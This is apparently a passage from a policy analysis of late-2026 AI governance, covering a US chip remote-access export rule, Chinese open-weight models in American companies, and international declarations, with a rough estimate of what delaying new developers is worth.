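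The law firm Morrison Foerster summarises the rule in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A seller anywhere in the world needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Reselling the chips or changing their use later can also require a licence. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get one. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies there, and it did not need those five governments' agreement.

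"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of a chip's speed. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. That is nearly 50 times the largest cluster that MIRI's proposed treaty would leave unmonitored. A company just under the threshold could repeat DeepSeek-V3's final training run in about five months.

A run of 10^26 FLOP would take the same 760 chips about 14 years. But if the compute needed for that capability fell 3-fold a year, a one-year run on those chips would be enough after about two and a half years of progress. If it fell 6-fold a year, a one-year run would be enough after about a year and a half. So this threshold, like the treaty's limits, would have to keep falling.

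The rule also depends on where a company has its headquarters, not on how safely it works. Chinese companies need a licence however careful they are, and companies from most other countries don't. This makes sense for a policy meant to preserve an American lead, but it leaves out many of the careless actors in premise 3.

#### What it may do to Chinese developers

The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, usually leaves six months between major releases. According to unnamed sources, Moonshot expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing. The forecast came a week after the rule took effect, and the complete cutoff it assumes may not happen.

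A longer interval between releases would delay everyone who relies on Moonshot's published models, by an amount that depends on how much progress each release brings. If each new model is still as close to the frontier at launch as before, the newest model would be six months old on average instead of three, so users would be about three months further behind. If each release brings only as much progress as it used to, Moonshot would advance at half its old speed and fall another six months behind every year.

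The Business Times also reports that Z.ai has delayed its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because American companies have become better at blocking distillation. This makes OpenAI and Anthropic suppliers, like the companies that provide chips, since they can refuse to serve a rival. However, AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which found developers using increasingly sophisticated ways to learn from American models.

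Shortages also push developers to use resources more efficiently. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters that the company says performs as well as models three or four times its size. If that is right, and other companies can copy the design, pressure on Chinese developers may make capable models cheaper for everyone to run.

#### How long it will last

The rule has no end date, but one government can change it at any time, and American policy has both loosened and tightened. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China by replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. In May, the bureau reminded exporters that sales to Chinese-owned companies outside China also needed licences, a requirement that the law firm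 Greenberg Traurig traces to 2023. The new limits on remote access came ten months after the January change.

The November rule also repealed most of a January 2025 framework that would have set worldwide terms for chip sales and controlled the export of some model weights. The repeal changed little in practice because the government had stopped enforcing the framework in May 2025, but it removed the only part of these controls that covered trained models rather than chips.

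### Chinese models in American companies

The day after the chip rule took effect, two Republican committee chairmen in the US House of Representatives, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a report on Chinese open-weight models that shows how hard it is to control a model after people have downloaded it. A company can adapt a model, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing where it came from (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Anyone can remove the safeguards from Z.ai's GLM-5.3 for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

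Governments cannot measure the spread of Chinese models by tracking payments. Airbnb uses a Chinese model in an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day, and DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that neither company has paid a Chinese developer or has a contract with one. DoorDash estimated that replacing one of its models could take six months.

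A government has much more power over a closed model than over an open one. AsiaOne's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* (2026) reports that the US government abruptly withdrew Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models over security concerns a month before Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July. Moonshot said K3 came close to Fable in performance. Because K3 is open, nobody can withdraw it from the people who have downloaded it.

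The chairmen's twelve recommendations include a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and a requirement to record which models a product contains (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). These would bind nobody until Congress or an agency adopted them, and then mainly companies that obey the law. They might protect a power company from a model with hidden flaws, but they would not stop an attacker from using the same model against the company.

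That danger is more relevant to the argument about cheap AI, and the House report includes an example. In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the committee, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool from China that ran on a DeepSeek model. An American ban on using Chinese models at work would not have stopped the attack.

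The chairmen also want a national effort to build American open-weight models that can compete with the Chinese ones. This could reduce dependence on China, but it would give a careless or hostile developer another source of weights, and the chip rule would not slow those releases either. Newcomers would not have to wait long for weights even if every Chinese company stopped publishing them, because American models like Amazon's Ergo would be available.

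### Declarations and invitations

Three international initiatives in November 2026 had wider aims than the chip rule but much less force.

The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) came out on 9 November, after talks hosted by President Macron. Six countries and ten companies signed, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The signers promised outside testing "where appropriate", alerts about serious incidents and ways to shut systems down, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The French safety group CeSIA said the call lacked teeth, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026).

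The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) acknowledges that no state, company or international organisation can manage all these risks alone. But the United States and China, the two governments with the most power over frontier developers, did not sign it. Shared alerts could still help by warning defenders about a new kind of attack before it spreads.

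In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, a statement of 30 November 2026, the UK Prime Minister's Office proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain will promote it during its 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes both the United States and China. The G20's membership makes the compact more promising than the Paris Call but also harder to agree on, and the members could easily settle for principles that none of them has to enforce.

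A week earlier, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called for countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The UN has the widest membership, but a voluntary framework, like any treaty, would not bind countries that declined to join. If the Security Council tried to impose one, either the United States or China could veto it. Taiwan, which makes the chips, belongs to neither the UN nor the G20, so it would have no vote in either body.

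| Measure | Whom it binds | How long it lasts | Would it stop a late, cheap developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chip rule | Sellers and owners of controlled chips worldwide, if they supply large amounts of computing to companies from China or other embargoed countries | Until the US government changes it | No, but it may delay the open models that developer would use |
| House report | Nobody yet, and mainly American contractors and infrastructure operators if adopted | No set period | No |
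| Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies, by promise only | No set period | No |
| Manchester Compact | Nobody yet, and the G20 members if they agree | Undecided | Not unless it gains limits and a way to enforce them |
| UN framework | Nobody yet | Undecided, with a target of agreement by late 2027 | Only if the oversight body could act against countries that refused |

### What a delay is worth

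Only the chip rule restricts anyone who has not agreed to it, and its likely effect is a delay. The model of non-compliance gives a rough estimate of the benefit. In the earlier example, the number of non-compliers starts at five and doubles every two years. If controls made every newcomer arrive six months later, there would be about 16% fewer non-compliers at any given date, and the yearly hazard would fall by about the same share. Survival would become less likely than not after about five and a half years instead of about five.

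A ten-year delay would leave 97% fewer non-compliers at any given date. Ten years might be long enough to refit buildings against pathogens or repair most critical software. But the number of non-compliers would still double every two years, so the hazard would eventually return to its earlier level. A delay meets the requirement only if something else reduces the hazard before the delay ends.

Limits on publishing weights could delay newcomers longer than limits on chips alone. Most of the leading companies that publish weights are in China or the United States. If both governments barred them from publishing models that reach a dangerous level of capability, newcomers might have to wait years instead of months. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a narrow version of this limit, a ban on publishing the weights of models with expert-level virology skills. The House chairmen favor publishing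 weights, at least for American models. Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, though the House report treats this as a way to exploit other countries' dependence rather than as a safety measure.

Such a ban would need the consent of two governments and could cover people everywhere. It would not affect models that are already public, and it would stop working once small groups could train a dangerous model. By then, governments would need either defences that kept the harm from such a model tolerable or a way to find and stop people using too few chips for any supplier to notice.
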